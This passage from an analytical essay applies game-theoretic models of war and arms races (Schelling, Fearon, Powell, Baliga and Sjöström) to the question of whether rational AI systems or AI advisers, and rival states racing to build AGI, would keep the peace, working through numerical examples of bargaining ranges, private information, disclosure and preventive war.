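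This supports the shared-interest argument, up to a point. Two systems that reason clearly and have a small, known risk of error need not conclude that they should go to war. But the risk grows with each chance to strike. If the chance of a mistaken attack is 5 percent at each opportunity, the chance of at least one passes 50 percent by the fourteenth. Systems that make decisions quickly could reach that level of risk early in a crisis unless their error rates are very low.

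Schelling shows how false alarms can make fear build on itself among rational players. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and with a given technology, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If West thinks an attack by East is more likely, it may respond to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack East by mistake. East then has more to fear and may also respond to weaker evidence, so war becomes more likely even though neither side has decided to start one.

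Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for stronger evidence. In Schelling's model, if the two sides are equally likely to attack without provocation and must have identical warning systems, they do best with none. But an inspector can't easily check such an agreement, because much depends on how long each side will wait and what risks it will accept in a future emergency. Schelling suggests that a richer state might pay to improve its rival's warning system, or visibly limit its own ability to launch a surprise attack. A state sometimes gains from limiting itself because its rival then has less reason to strike first.

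### When talk calms the fear

Schelling's first model assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, drop that assumption and get a much worse result. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Only each government knows its own cost of building, which may be political or psychological as well as financial. Almost all governments would prefer that neither side build. A few have costs so low that they would build whatever the other did.

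A made-up example shows how those few can affect everyone else. Suppose a government loses 10 if only its rival builds, and gains 0.08, before its own costs, if only it builds. Building costs it anywhere between 0 and 8, with every value equally likely. Only the 1 percent of governments with costs below 0.08 would always build. But a government that sees a 1 percent chance of facing a newly armed rival will build if its cost is below about 0.18, which raises the share who build to 2.2 percent. Because the danger is now larger, more governments build, and the share rises to 3.8 percent, then 5.7 percent. After fourteen steps every government builds, although 99 percent of them would have preferred that neither side did.

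Baliga and Sjöström prove that fear can lead every government to build weapons, however rare the most aggressive governments are. Let F(c) be the share of governments whose cost of building is c or less, and let d be the loss from being the only side that doesn't build. Every government builds if F(c) × d is at least c at every possible cost c. Fear no longer has this effect if governments with low costs are rare enough. It also doesn't if one side's preferences become common knowledge, because the other side then has no reason to fear it.

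A government that thought only two steps ahead might stay unarmed, while a capable AI system would follow the reasoning to the end and arm. In their model, Baliga and Sjöström find that leaders who understand the situation perfectly still end up in an arms race. They contrast this result with the view of the political scientist Robert Jervis, who blamed such arms races partly on leaders who did not understand them.

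Talk can help even if nobody can enforce what either side says. This is surprising, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström get around this problem by dividing governments into three groups by their cost of arming. "Very tough" governments have the lowest costs, "fairly tough" ones have higher costs, and "normal" ones have the highest. When governments that are always aggressive are rare, nearly all governments are normal.

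Before deciding whether to build, each government announces that it is a dove or a hawk. Normal governments say "dove" and mean it. Very tough ones also say "dove", but then build. Fairly tough ones say "hawk", because they care most about matching the other side and saying "hawk" lets them know what it will do. If both say "hawk", neither builds, but if only one says it, both build. When both say "dove", they know that neither is fairly tough. Fear of the few very tough governments then no longer spreads through the fairly tough ones to the normal ones, and the chance of an arms race can fall from certainty to almost zero.

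The drawback is that a normal government sometimes trusts a very tough one and ends up with fewer weapons. Baliga and Sjöström give Britain's dealings with Germany as an example. In 1912 Britain sought a pause in building warships and was ready to arm if Germany refused. Germany took a hard line, and an arms race followed. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of its own, but Hitler did not intend to keep it. Communication may also fail to prevent an arms race, because the same model has another equilibrium in which the governments ignore each other's messages and all build weapons.

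Baliga and Sjöström also point out that talk can't repair a faulty warning system or help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows that the other wants to attack whatever either says. They warn that a large first-strike advantage can turn the decision to start a war into a prisoner's dilemma. So two AI systems with a direct line between them could calm a crisis in the first version of the surprise-attack game, where striking first is worth 10 and war means a loss of 15, but not in the second, where striking first is worth 20.

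Outsiders may also manipulate a conflict between two decision-makers. Baliga and Sjöström study this in later work by adding an extremist as a third player.

### When repetition makes restraint pay

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma may still cooperate if they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other later. This reasoning doesn't apply well to a world war, which might leave nobody able to fight another. It applies better to rivalries made up of smaller acts, such as cyberattacks, sabotage or seizures of territory. Suppose West and East face a similar dispute every year. Both follow a rule game theorists call grim trigger, under which each side holds back until the other attacks, then attacks every year after that.

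Let δ be the weight that West gives to next year compared with this year. Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Attacking gives West T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Comparing the two shows that West should hold back if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If striking first is worth 20, West gets 65 from attacking a restrained East, 60 from peace and 45 when both attack. The condition is then δ ≥ 5/20, or 0.25, so even an impatient state would hold back. If striking first is worth 30, West gets 75 from attacking a restrained East, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 15/30, or 0.5. East needs the same patience in each case. Grim trigger is also harsh, because one attack made by mistake ends the peace permanently.

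This cooperation fails if both sides know which round is the last. If their rivalry will end after ten years, for example, neither has anything to lose by attacking in the tenth. Both will attack then whatever happened in the ninth year, so neither can reward restraint or punish an attack in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. A confident forecast that one side will have overwhelming superiority by a certain date could have a similar effect.

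A random ending does less damage, but it still makes the future less valuable. Suppose there is a chance each year that one side gains a decisive lead, and that what follows doesn't depend on who held back earlier. If West gives next year a weight of 0.9 and needs an effective weight of 0.5, it can tolerate a yearly chance of up to 44 percent. With a weight of only 0.6, the limit falls to about 17 percent.

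An attack that might bring the decisive lead is more dangerous, because the victim may then be unable to retaliate. If half the time a successful attacker escapes punishment and goes on receiving 60 a year, the patience that West needs rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the attacker always escapes, attacking is the better choice unless West values next year as much as this one.

### What models of US-China restraint assume

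Recent models of the United States and China are mostly about restraint in developing AI, but the same four payoffs apply if we replace "attack" with "race ahead". The models differ on which game the two countries are playing, largely because they are built on different assumptions about the gain from being first and about who bears the danger.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study two countries that can each develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less attention to safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Accelerating alone improves a country's chance of developing AGI first, but if either country accelerates, both bear the expected harm from a catastrophe.

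Suppose the first country to build AGI receives a payoff of 100 and the second receives 40. A country that accelerates alone comes first 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the catastrophe risk reduces each country's payoff by 10, accelerating is better whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it reduces each payoff by 30, they are in a stag hunt, and restraint is better for a country that is more than 60 percent sure its rival will also show restraint. That threshold is 18/30, the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared loss, just as West and East's threshold was the value of surprise divided by the loss from war.

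Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, but Chan (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *China is scared of AI*. American AI leaders, according to Chan, fear that AI systems may soon improve themselves faster than people can control, while Chinese companies think that point is a long way off and Chinese policymakers seem to agree. If the United States puts the shared cost at 30 and China puts it at 10, China will accelerate whatever the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, will accelerate too. So it isn't enough for one side to recognise the danger. Chan does see possible common ground in fears of cyberattacks and runaway systems.

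In a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI can arrive in any round, which ends the game. Until then, countries also earn something from ordinary progress. In one case, the catastrophe is a loss of 10 and neither country punishes the other for accelerating. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, restraint holds when ordinary progress earns a country about 0.9 more per round under joint restraint than by racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be 8. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is close.

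Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Repeated play makes cooperation possible only under certain conditions, so it can't be relied on to produce restraint. Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes growing risks to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

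*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the most favourable result for the shared-interest argument. It models two firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

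Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which firms slow down so that safety research can keep up. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is.

- At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms earn more when both race. The model leaves out harm to everyone else.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. As in a stag hunt, the firms can be stuck racing even though both would prefer to pace.
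- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

In one of their examples, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profits respond twice as strongly to its own progress as to its rival's. The boundaries between the three cases then fall at risk levels of 0.5 and 1, where risk is the rate at which disaster threatens a pair of racing firms. Faster safety research, greater patience and higher risk all favour pacing.

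When the risk is high, then, a shared danger can rule out constant racing even if neither firm trusts the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends on how far the leader has gone beyond safety research, so the leader can reduce it alone by pausing. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that one accelerating country exposes both to the full harm, so a country that holds back alone is no safer. War is usually closer to Abraham and colleagues' case. If East has decided to strike, West can't prevent the war by holding back, though it might still limit the destruction by not striking in return.

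Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden until they deploy a new model. The longer a firm's progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival can react. When risk is intermediate and the danger cannot grow too large, joint pacing works only if this delay is short enough.

Commentators often disagree about which game describes the competition between the United States and China, without stating the payoffs they assume. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), call it a stag hunt because cooperation could prevent dangerous misunderstandings and bring gains from trade. An undated commentary in China-US Focus treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, citing American policies that put national interests first. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*,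 argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If the game is played only once, restraint is rational only if each state prefers joint restraint to getting ahead and is confident enough that the other will hold back.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, emphasises confidence and argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, draws the opposite conclusion. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", so the United States shouldn't hand the contest to China. Someone who thinks the countries are in a stag hunt could agree with Sacks if their confidence in China were below the threshold. Better verification might change that person's mind. It would not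 be enough for someone who believes, as Trump has repeatedly said, that the country leading in AI "wins", because the temptation to race could then outweigh the benefits of restraint.

Another approach is to reduce the temptation with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If states believe the threat, T falls below R and a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Making the threat could also make things worse, since a state that expects sabotage may strike first.

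Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress to get China to agree to a mutual slowdown. Salib also argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. How much each side gains from restraint therefore depends on the terms of the deal. In the surprise-attack game, West holds back partly because peace gives it 60. If peace gave it only 50, West would do better to strike even if it were certain that East would not.

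## Work out which settlements both sides prefer to war

West and East will each hold back only if they prefer peace to war, so we need to know which settlements both sides prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) built the standard model of this around the puzzle of why states fight. War harms both sides, so they would do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome it would produce. A state's expectation of gaining from war doesn't solve the puzzle, because it may only mean that war is better than the status quo, and a new settlement might be better than either. The lack of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they fail to find a settlement that spares them the harm of war.

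### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states dispute something they can divide, and x is the share that goes to state A. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. War costs A and B the amounts c_A and c_B, measured on the same scale as the prize. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both prefer a settlement to war whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of war. West would rather fight than accept less than 45, and East would rather fight than accept less than 25, so West's share can run from 45 to 75. If war costs each side 30 instead of 15, the range runs from 30 to 90.

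As long as war would do any harm, there are settlements that both sides prefer to it, and there are more of them when both would lose more by fighting. This gives the shared-interest argument a firm starting point, though the result requires that both sides recognise there is one true probability of victory, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize however they like.

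A wider range doesn't determine where in it the two sides will settle, though. West gets about 75 if it can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, and about 45 if East can. If each side would lose 30 by fighting, those figures become 90 and 30. The right to make the final offer is then worth 60 instead of 30, so a larger shared interest in peace gives the two sides more to quarrel about.

### A final offer to an opponent of unknown strength

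So far both sides have known that West would win with probability 0.6. Suppose instead that West would win with probability 0.8 if East is weak and 0.4 if East is strong, and that only East knows which it is. (If West thinks the two cases equally likely, its overall chance of winning is still 0.6.) Facts about strength or resolve that only one side knows are called private information. West makes one final offer, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 15.

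| | Weak East | Strong East |
|---|---|---|
| East's payoff from war | 5 | 45 |
| Largest share East would let West have | 95 | 55 |
| West's payoff from war | 65 | 25 |

West can ask for 55, which East will accept whether it is weak or strong. Or it can ask for 95, which a weak East will accept but a strong East will answer with war, an outcome worth 25 to West. If w is the probability that East is weak, asking for 95 is better when 95w + 25(1 − w) is more than 55, or when w is above 3/7. At even odds, asking for 95 gets West 60 on average, so West makes no mistake by gambling, even though war breaks out half the time.

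Now suppose each side loses 30 by fighting. A strong East would let West have 70, and a weak East would give up all 100 to avoid a war it values at −10. If West demands all 100, a strong East fights and West ends up with 10. If w is the probability that East is weak, demanding 100 is better for West than settling for 70 when 100w + 10(1 − w) is more than 70, so w has to be above 2/3. At even odds West now makes the safe offer, which gives it 70, and there is no war.

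So a higher stake in peace prevents only the wars that would have happened when w was between 3/7 and 2/3. If West is 70 percent sure that East is weak, it still gambles when war becomes twice as destructive, and war still breaks out 30 percent of the time. The two sides' average combined loss therefore rises from 9 to 18.

If war did enough damage to each side, such as 60, even a strong East would hand over everything rather than fight, so West could demand all 100 without risking war. This case may seem more realistic to someone thinking of nuclear war. But the peace would be entirely on West's terms, and it depends on only West being able to make a final demand. If East could make one too, the two sides would be back in the game of chicken.

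Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes West's choice as a trade-off between risk and return: a more generous offer is more likely to be enough, but leaves less for the side that makes it. The same trade-off appears when the two sides agree about relative strength and West is unsure only how much East would lose in a war. Let z be the amount by which West's demand exceeds 60. East will fight if its loss from war is less than z. According to Fearon, West's best demand satisfies

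h(z) / (1 − H(z)) = 1 / (z + c),

where c is West's own loss from war, H(z) is the chance that East's loss is below z, and h(z) is how fast that chance rises. The left side measures the risk that a slightly larger demand will tip East into fighting, given that East would have accepted the current one.

Suppose East's loss from war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, and West's is 15. West asks for 67.5 and runs a 25 percent risk of war. If we double every loss, so that East's lies between 0 and 60 and West's is 30, West asks for 75 and the risk is still 25 percent. If each side's original loss instead rises by 15, and both know it, East's lies between 15 and 45 and West's is 30. West again asks for 75, but there is no risk of war.

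So the infrastructure version of the argument works only if both sides have valuable data centres at risk and each knows fairly well how much the other values its own. If the stakes grow and uncertainty about them grows in proportion, the danger of war can stay the same.

Private information also makes individual wars hard to predict. Once West has made a risky demand, war depends on whether East would rather fight than accept it, which West doesn't know. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's, compares explaining why a particular war started to explaining why a coin came up heads.

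### Disagreement, bluffing and signals

Sometimes both sides are optimistic about winning. Suppose war would cost each side 15, West puts its chance of winning at 0.8, and East puts West's chance at 0.4. West will then insist on at least 65, and East will concede at most 55. At that cost, no settlement is acceptable to both once their estimates differ by more than 0.3. If war would cost each side 30, their estimates can differ by up to 0.6, so a higher stake in peace helps here too.

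Fearon argues that fully rational opponents can disagree like this only if they have different information. If they have the same information but reach different estimates, at least one has reasoned imperfectly about a complicated world. Each should also treat the other's confidence as evidence. Yet Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took an adversary's firmness in a crisis as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. AI advisers could probably help most by routinely making that inference, which would prevent some wars that human leaders stumble into. But two systems with different training might still interpret the same evidence differently.

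When the difference comes from secrets, East can't resolve it just by telling West how strong it is, because a weak East gains by claiming to be strong. A weak East gets 5 if West asks for 95, but 45 if West believes that East is strong and asks for 55. West will therefore ignore the claim. Fearon proves that, in his model, talk alone changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random. Talk helped in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race because some governments there wanted to match what their rival did. Here, East wants West to demand less, however strong East is.

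The crisis of July 1914 followed this pattern. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador three days later that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, the warning had little effect. Germany's chancellor hid how strongly Germany was backing Austria so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor. As a result, Britain's foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

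States can make their claims more believable by backing them with risky or burdensome actions, such as mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. These signals work only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to send them. Determined states fear war least, so the signals that work best are often the ones that make war more likely.

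### Proving strength without giving it away

Evidence would be better than talk or mobilisation. An AI system might be able to let a rival examine it, or its forces, in a way that no general could. If East can prove its strength without losing anything by doing so, a process that economists call unraveling may follow, as Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni explain in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* The strongest players reveal their strength because their opponents will then back down. Opponents then know that anyone who stays silent is not among the strongest, so the next strongest have nothing to gain by hiding, and so on down. In the example, West would ask for 55 from an East that proved its strength and 95 from an East that didn't, and they would never fight.

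Japan in 1904 shows one reason this may fail. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew more about their own untested army. According to Fearon, they couldn't correct Russia's mistake because Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

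*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) includes this problem in a model of war. Suppose East has a weak point at one of two sites. If West raids the right site, West gains 10 and East loses 20, but if West raids the wrong one, West loses 15. West won't guess, because at even odds it would lose 2.5 on average. But if East lets in inspectors to confirm that its army is strong, they will also find the weak point. A strong East therefore keeps them out, West mistakes it for a weak one, and they fight even though East could have proved its strength.

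Even without a weak point, East may have little reason to build a system that can prove how strong it is. When West makes the final offer, it leaves a strong East with 45, the same as East would get from war. If West thinks both kinds of East are equally likely, proof prevents war and raises West's average payoff from 60 to 75, but East's stays at 25. If West thinks East is weak with probability 0.4, it would make the safe offer of 45 even without proof, so proof prevents no wars. Its only effect is to let West identify a weak East and offer it less, which lowers East's average payoff from 45 to 29.

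The theory of disclosure suggests that this isn't unique to the example. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers cases in which one party, if it learned everything about the other, would leave the other with the least it would accept. In some equilibria, the party with the evidence does worse than it would if it had no way to show any.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar about AI systems. In one example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses how hard to hit it. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

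| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker that can't tell a strong defender from a weak one does best with a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. Suppose there is also an AI system that has exactly the same goals as the defender, knows how strong the defender is and can publish proof. When the defender is strong, the system publishes proof and the attacker stays away. When no proof appears, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of −3.5.

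The system makes no errors, but it harms its own side because the attacker knows it is there and knows what it will do. Binding it in advance to say nothing would restore the payoff of 2. In another example, the system informs only the defender, in private, and the defender's payoff still drops from 3 to 2 because the attacker expects a well-informed opponent and changes its choice. These examples prove that such cases exist but don't show that they are common. They still count against the adviser version of the shared-interest argument, which assumes that a loyal and well-informed system can only help its state.

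DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side uses a device, such as a computer program, that reveals its secrets only if the other side's device will do the same and then carry out an agreed settlement. A side that submits a different device learns nothing and is punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any possible outcome that gives each side at least what the other couldn't stop it from getting. This includes any such outcome that is efficient, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

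Clifton and colleagues suggest that the systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. This would solve East's problem with the inspectors. But DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no existing system had these abilities, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that schemes that require players to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

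### Prizes that can't be divided

Some disputes seem to have no possible compromise. Two claimants can't both sit on one throne, and two religions may each want sole control of a holy site. If no available outcome falls inside the bargaining range, war could be rational.

Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars. States can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898. When only two outcomes are possible, the sides can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Nobody proposed before the Franco-Prussian War that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, but only political custom prevented it.

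Powell also shows that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. Suppose West and East draw lots for the whole prize and West has a 60 percent chance of winning. The draw is worth 60 to West and 40 to East, compared with 45 and 25 from war. Both sides prefer a draw to war whenever West's chance is between 45 and 75 percent, which is the same range as before, but in chances of winning the whole prize rather than shares of it. Even a side that enjoys risk prefers the draw, because it offers the same gamble as war without the destruction.

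AI might make such lotteries more acceptable. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) describes a hypothetical war simulator that both countries trust. They run it once and give the territory to whichever side wins the simulated war. But the simulator needs accurate figures about both armies, and each side has the usual reason to exaggerate its own strength. The loser also has to accept the result. If West loses the simulated war, it gets nothing, while a real war would still be worth 45 to it, so the agreement needs some way to stop West from fighting anyway.

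### A list of reasons to fight

In their taxonomy, Clifton and colleagues try to list every reason why rational AI systems might end up in a conflict that all of them would have preferred to avoid. By rational they mean that a system maximises its expected payoff, given its beliefs. Their full list has six entries:

- One side has private information that it can't or won't disclose.
- The sides can't commit themselves to a peaceful outcome.
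- The prize is indivisible and they have no way to use a lottery.
- They settle into a bad equilibrium although a better one exists, like two stag hunters who both chase rabbits.
- They miscoordinate, because each aims for a peaceful outcome but misjudges what the other will do.
- One side refuses to cooperate because it thinks the other may punish cooperation.

They argue informally that this list is exhaustive, although they consider some entries, such as the last, implausible. Earlier work in game theory shows that players without secrets can reach, as an equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, provided they can make conditional commitments and use a shared lottery. So if every equilibrium is bad for such players, they must lack either the commitments or the lottery. If players do have secrets, and disclosing them would remove the conflict,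 something must be preventing disclosure. In every remaining case, a good equilibrium exists and the players have failed to reach it.

The argument seems sound, but partly because the last three entries cover any such failure, whatever its cause. The list is more useful as a guide to where to look than as evidence about how likely war is. It also assumes that each side is a single rational agent, so it doesn't cover a system that miscalculates. It may also not cover a system serving a leader who profits from a war that leaves the country worse off, because that leader may not see the war as a failure.

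Miscoordination is the main addition to Fearon, who assumes that rational states will find a good equilibrium if there is one, and thinks it far-fetched that two states would get stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt. It matters here because a shared interest does little to prevent it. Suppose West binds itself to accept nothing below 65 and East simultaneously binds itself to accept nothing below 45. Each could have accepted the other's demand, but the two demands add up to 110, so they fight. If war does 30 worth of damage to each side, West could demand 80 and East 60, and each would still prefer the other's demand to war. The greater damage widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, which gives both more room to demand too much.

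Greater openness doesn't solve this if each side must commit before it sees what the other has done. Clifton and colleagues suggest fallback rules instead. For example, two systems could agree to bargain again if their demands clash, before either carries out a threat.

### Systems that want the other side to lose

All of this assumes that each side counts its own losses from war and doesn't care about its rival's. A spiteful system would value its rival's losses for their own sake. *Freeing Thucydides* dismisses such systems as contrived. Clifton and colleagues agree that pure spite is unlikely, along with what they call unforgivingness, a preference for punishing a rival indefinitely over accepting a worse settlement. But they treat these as extremes, and argue that milder versions make every other cause of conflict worse by shrinking the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

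If West and East each count every unit the other loses as half a unit gained, the bargaining range narrows from 45–75 to 55–65. If each counts the other's losses in full, the only settlement that neither would reject in favour of war is 60 for West and 40 for East. Raising each side's losses from war to 30 then doesn't widen the range, because the value each places on the other's extra loss cancels out its own, so a shared stake in peace does not make such systems any more likely to settle.

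Spite could arise without anyone intending it. If developers select the systems that beat their opponents by the most, a system can do well by hurting an opponent even when this also harms itself somewhat. A military system trained on war games scored only by who finished ahead would face this pressure. Spite could also come from misreading human behaviour. People in negotiations often wrongly assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, and a system that learned from them might mistake this error for a wish to do harm.

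### Whether sufficiently rational systems would ever fight

Some people who think about superintelligent AI argue that two sufficiently rational systems would avoid war because it wastes resources. They would instead work out who would win, divide the prize accordingly and keep what the war would have destroyed. If one had a secret advantage, the other could promise it a larger share, provided a safe check confirmed it. Or they could hand everything over to a jointly built successor that pursued both their goals.

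DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem supports this view, because it shows that systems with ideal powers of disclosure and commitment always have an efficient equilibrium available. It doesn't show that they would choose the same one, and the result depends heavily on those powers. If "sufficiently rational" includes being able to prove what one privately knows and bind one's future behaviour, the claim is nearly true by definition. We then need to know whether real systems would have those powers in a crisis.

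Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems might not become transparent to each other. Systems may become able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves to be transparent. Redesign may take time, and a system that stopped to do it could fall dangerously behind its rival. Some systems may also be so complex that a rival could learn how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. Partial progress toward transparency could do harm, since a side may make more threats once its threats are more believable.

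Peace between such systems could also be wasteful. If the settlement depends on each side's odds of winning a war, each 0.1 increase in West's chance of victory moves both ends of the bargaining range up by 10. West would then be willing to spend nearly 10 on weapons it never expected to use, and East would have the same reason to do so.

History also gives reason to doubt that ignorance is the main cause of war. If it were, wars should end once the two sides understood each other's strength and resolve. Powell cites Fearon's finding that fighters in civil wars usually reach this understanding after a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five. Before the Second World War, learning more made Britain readier to fight. Its leaders made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and chose war as they became confident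 that they could not satisfy him. In a model where private information is the only obstacle to peace, a fully informed state would always rather make the concession needed for peace, however large, than suffer the losses of fighting. Powell concludes that something other than private information must cause such wars, and points to large, rapid shifts of power between states that cannot commit to how they will act later.

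## Check whether a settlement survives a shift in power

So far we have assumed that West's chance of winning a war is constant. Now suppose East is catching up. West would win a war today with probability 0.8, but that will fall to 0.3 once East's new weapons are in service, and both sides know it. They dispute a prize worth 100 today and another worth 100 later. A war today would decide who gets both, and each side would lose 15 in value by fighting.

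Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 200 − 15 = 145 to West and 0.2 × 200 − 15 = 25 to East. That adds up to 170, but peace leaves the full 200 to divide, so many settlements would be better for both than fighting. For instance, West could take all 100 today and 60 later, leaving East with 40.

But East won't hand over the 60 when the time comes. A later war would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 to West, so East can offer 15 and West will accept it. West foresees this. It can expect at most 100 + 15 = 115 from peace, so it attacks today.

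This is a commitment problem, and it results in a preventive war even though neither side has miscalculated or kept a secret. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising side would like to guarantee its future restraint and the declining side would like to accept, but both know the guarantee won't bind the rising side once power has shifted.

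### Why dreading war more may not prevent it

According to the shared-interest argument, West and East should become more peaceful as war becomes more destructive. The table shows how West's payoffs change if each side loses 30 in a war instead of 15. The "later gains" are the losses the two sides avoid by not fighting in the second period.

| West's payoff from | War costs each side 15 | War costs each side 30 |
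|---|---|---|
| War today | 145 | 130 |
| Peace, if East takes all the later gains | 115 | 100 |
| Peace, if they split the later gains equally | 130 | 130 |

If East takes all the later gains, West is 30 better off attacking in both cases. The extra damage makes war today less attractive, but it makes waiting equally less attractive, because West will be readier to give in later and East will take advantage of that.

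If the two sides instead split the benefit of avoiding the next war equally, peace is worth 130 to West. West is then indifferent between war and peace at losses of 30, and prefers peace at larger losses. Whether a shared dislike of war prevents the current war therefore depends on who gets that benefit. A rising power that can make take-it-or-leave-it demands has little reason to share it.

Very large war losses would deter West from attacking, however East behaved later. If West stood to lose more than 60 in a war, it would rather take the 100 today and get nothing afterwards. A nuclear war could easily be that bad. But West would then be keeping the peace by giving up the whole second prize.

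Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war. The surplus from peace is the total to be divided minus the amounts the two sides can each secure by fighting now. If the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next, that side cannot credibly promise enough to satisfy its rival, and war follows.

When war costs each side 15, East can secure 25 now and 55 later, an increase of 30. The surplus is also 30, so West and East are exactly on the boundary. If war instead costs each side 30, the increase is still 30 but the surplus is 60. Peace is then possible, but only if West gets at least half of the later gains. A greater shared interest can therefore make peace possible without ensuring that the two sides reach it.

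### The speed of a lead

East can compensate West for West's coming decline only with what East has today. West's fair share of the first prize is about 80, so East can add at most about 20. That is enough if West's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but not if it falls to 0.3.

A slower decline is easier to compensate for. Suppose a prize of 100 comes up every year indefinitely, West values each year's prize at 90 percent of the previous year's, and a war today settles every later dispute. With an 80 percent chance of winning and a loss of 15 from fighting, West values war at 0.8 × 1,000 − 15 = 785. If East will give West only the minimum needed to avoid war in later years, handing over this year's whole prize prevents war now only if West's chance of winning falls by no more than about 2.4 percentage points by next year. Doubling the losses from war raises that limit to just 2.6 points,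 because the losses occur once and are small compared with the total value of the yearly prizes.

Permanent destruction is a stronger deterrent. In one of Powell's models, war destroys a fraction d of every future prize, and the rising side's chance of winning jumps by an amount D. If the states are patient enough, the declining side attacks whenever

D(1 − d) > d.

A jump of 0.5 therefore leads to war unless war would permanently destroy at least a third of everything. The model also favours the declining side, because that side makes all the offers and so keeps the later gains. The infrastructure version of the shared-interest argument is more convincing if neither side could rebuild what it lost. Data centres that a country could replace in two years would do much less to deter war.

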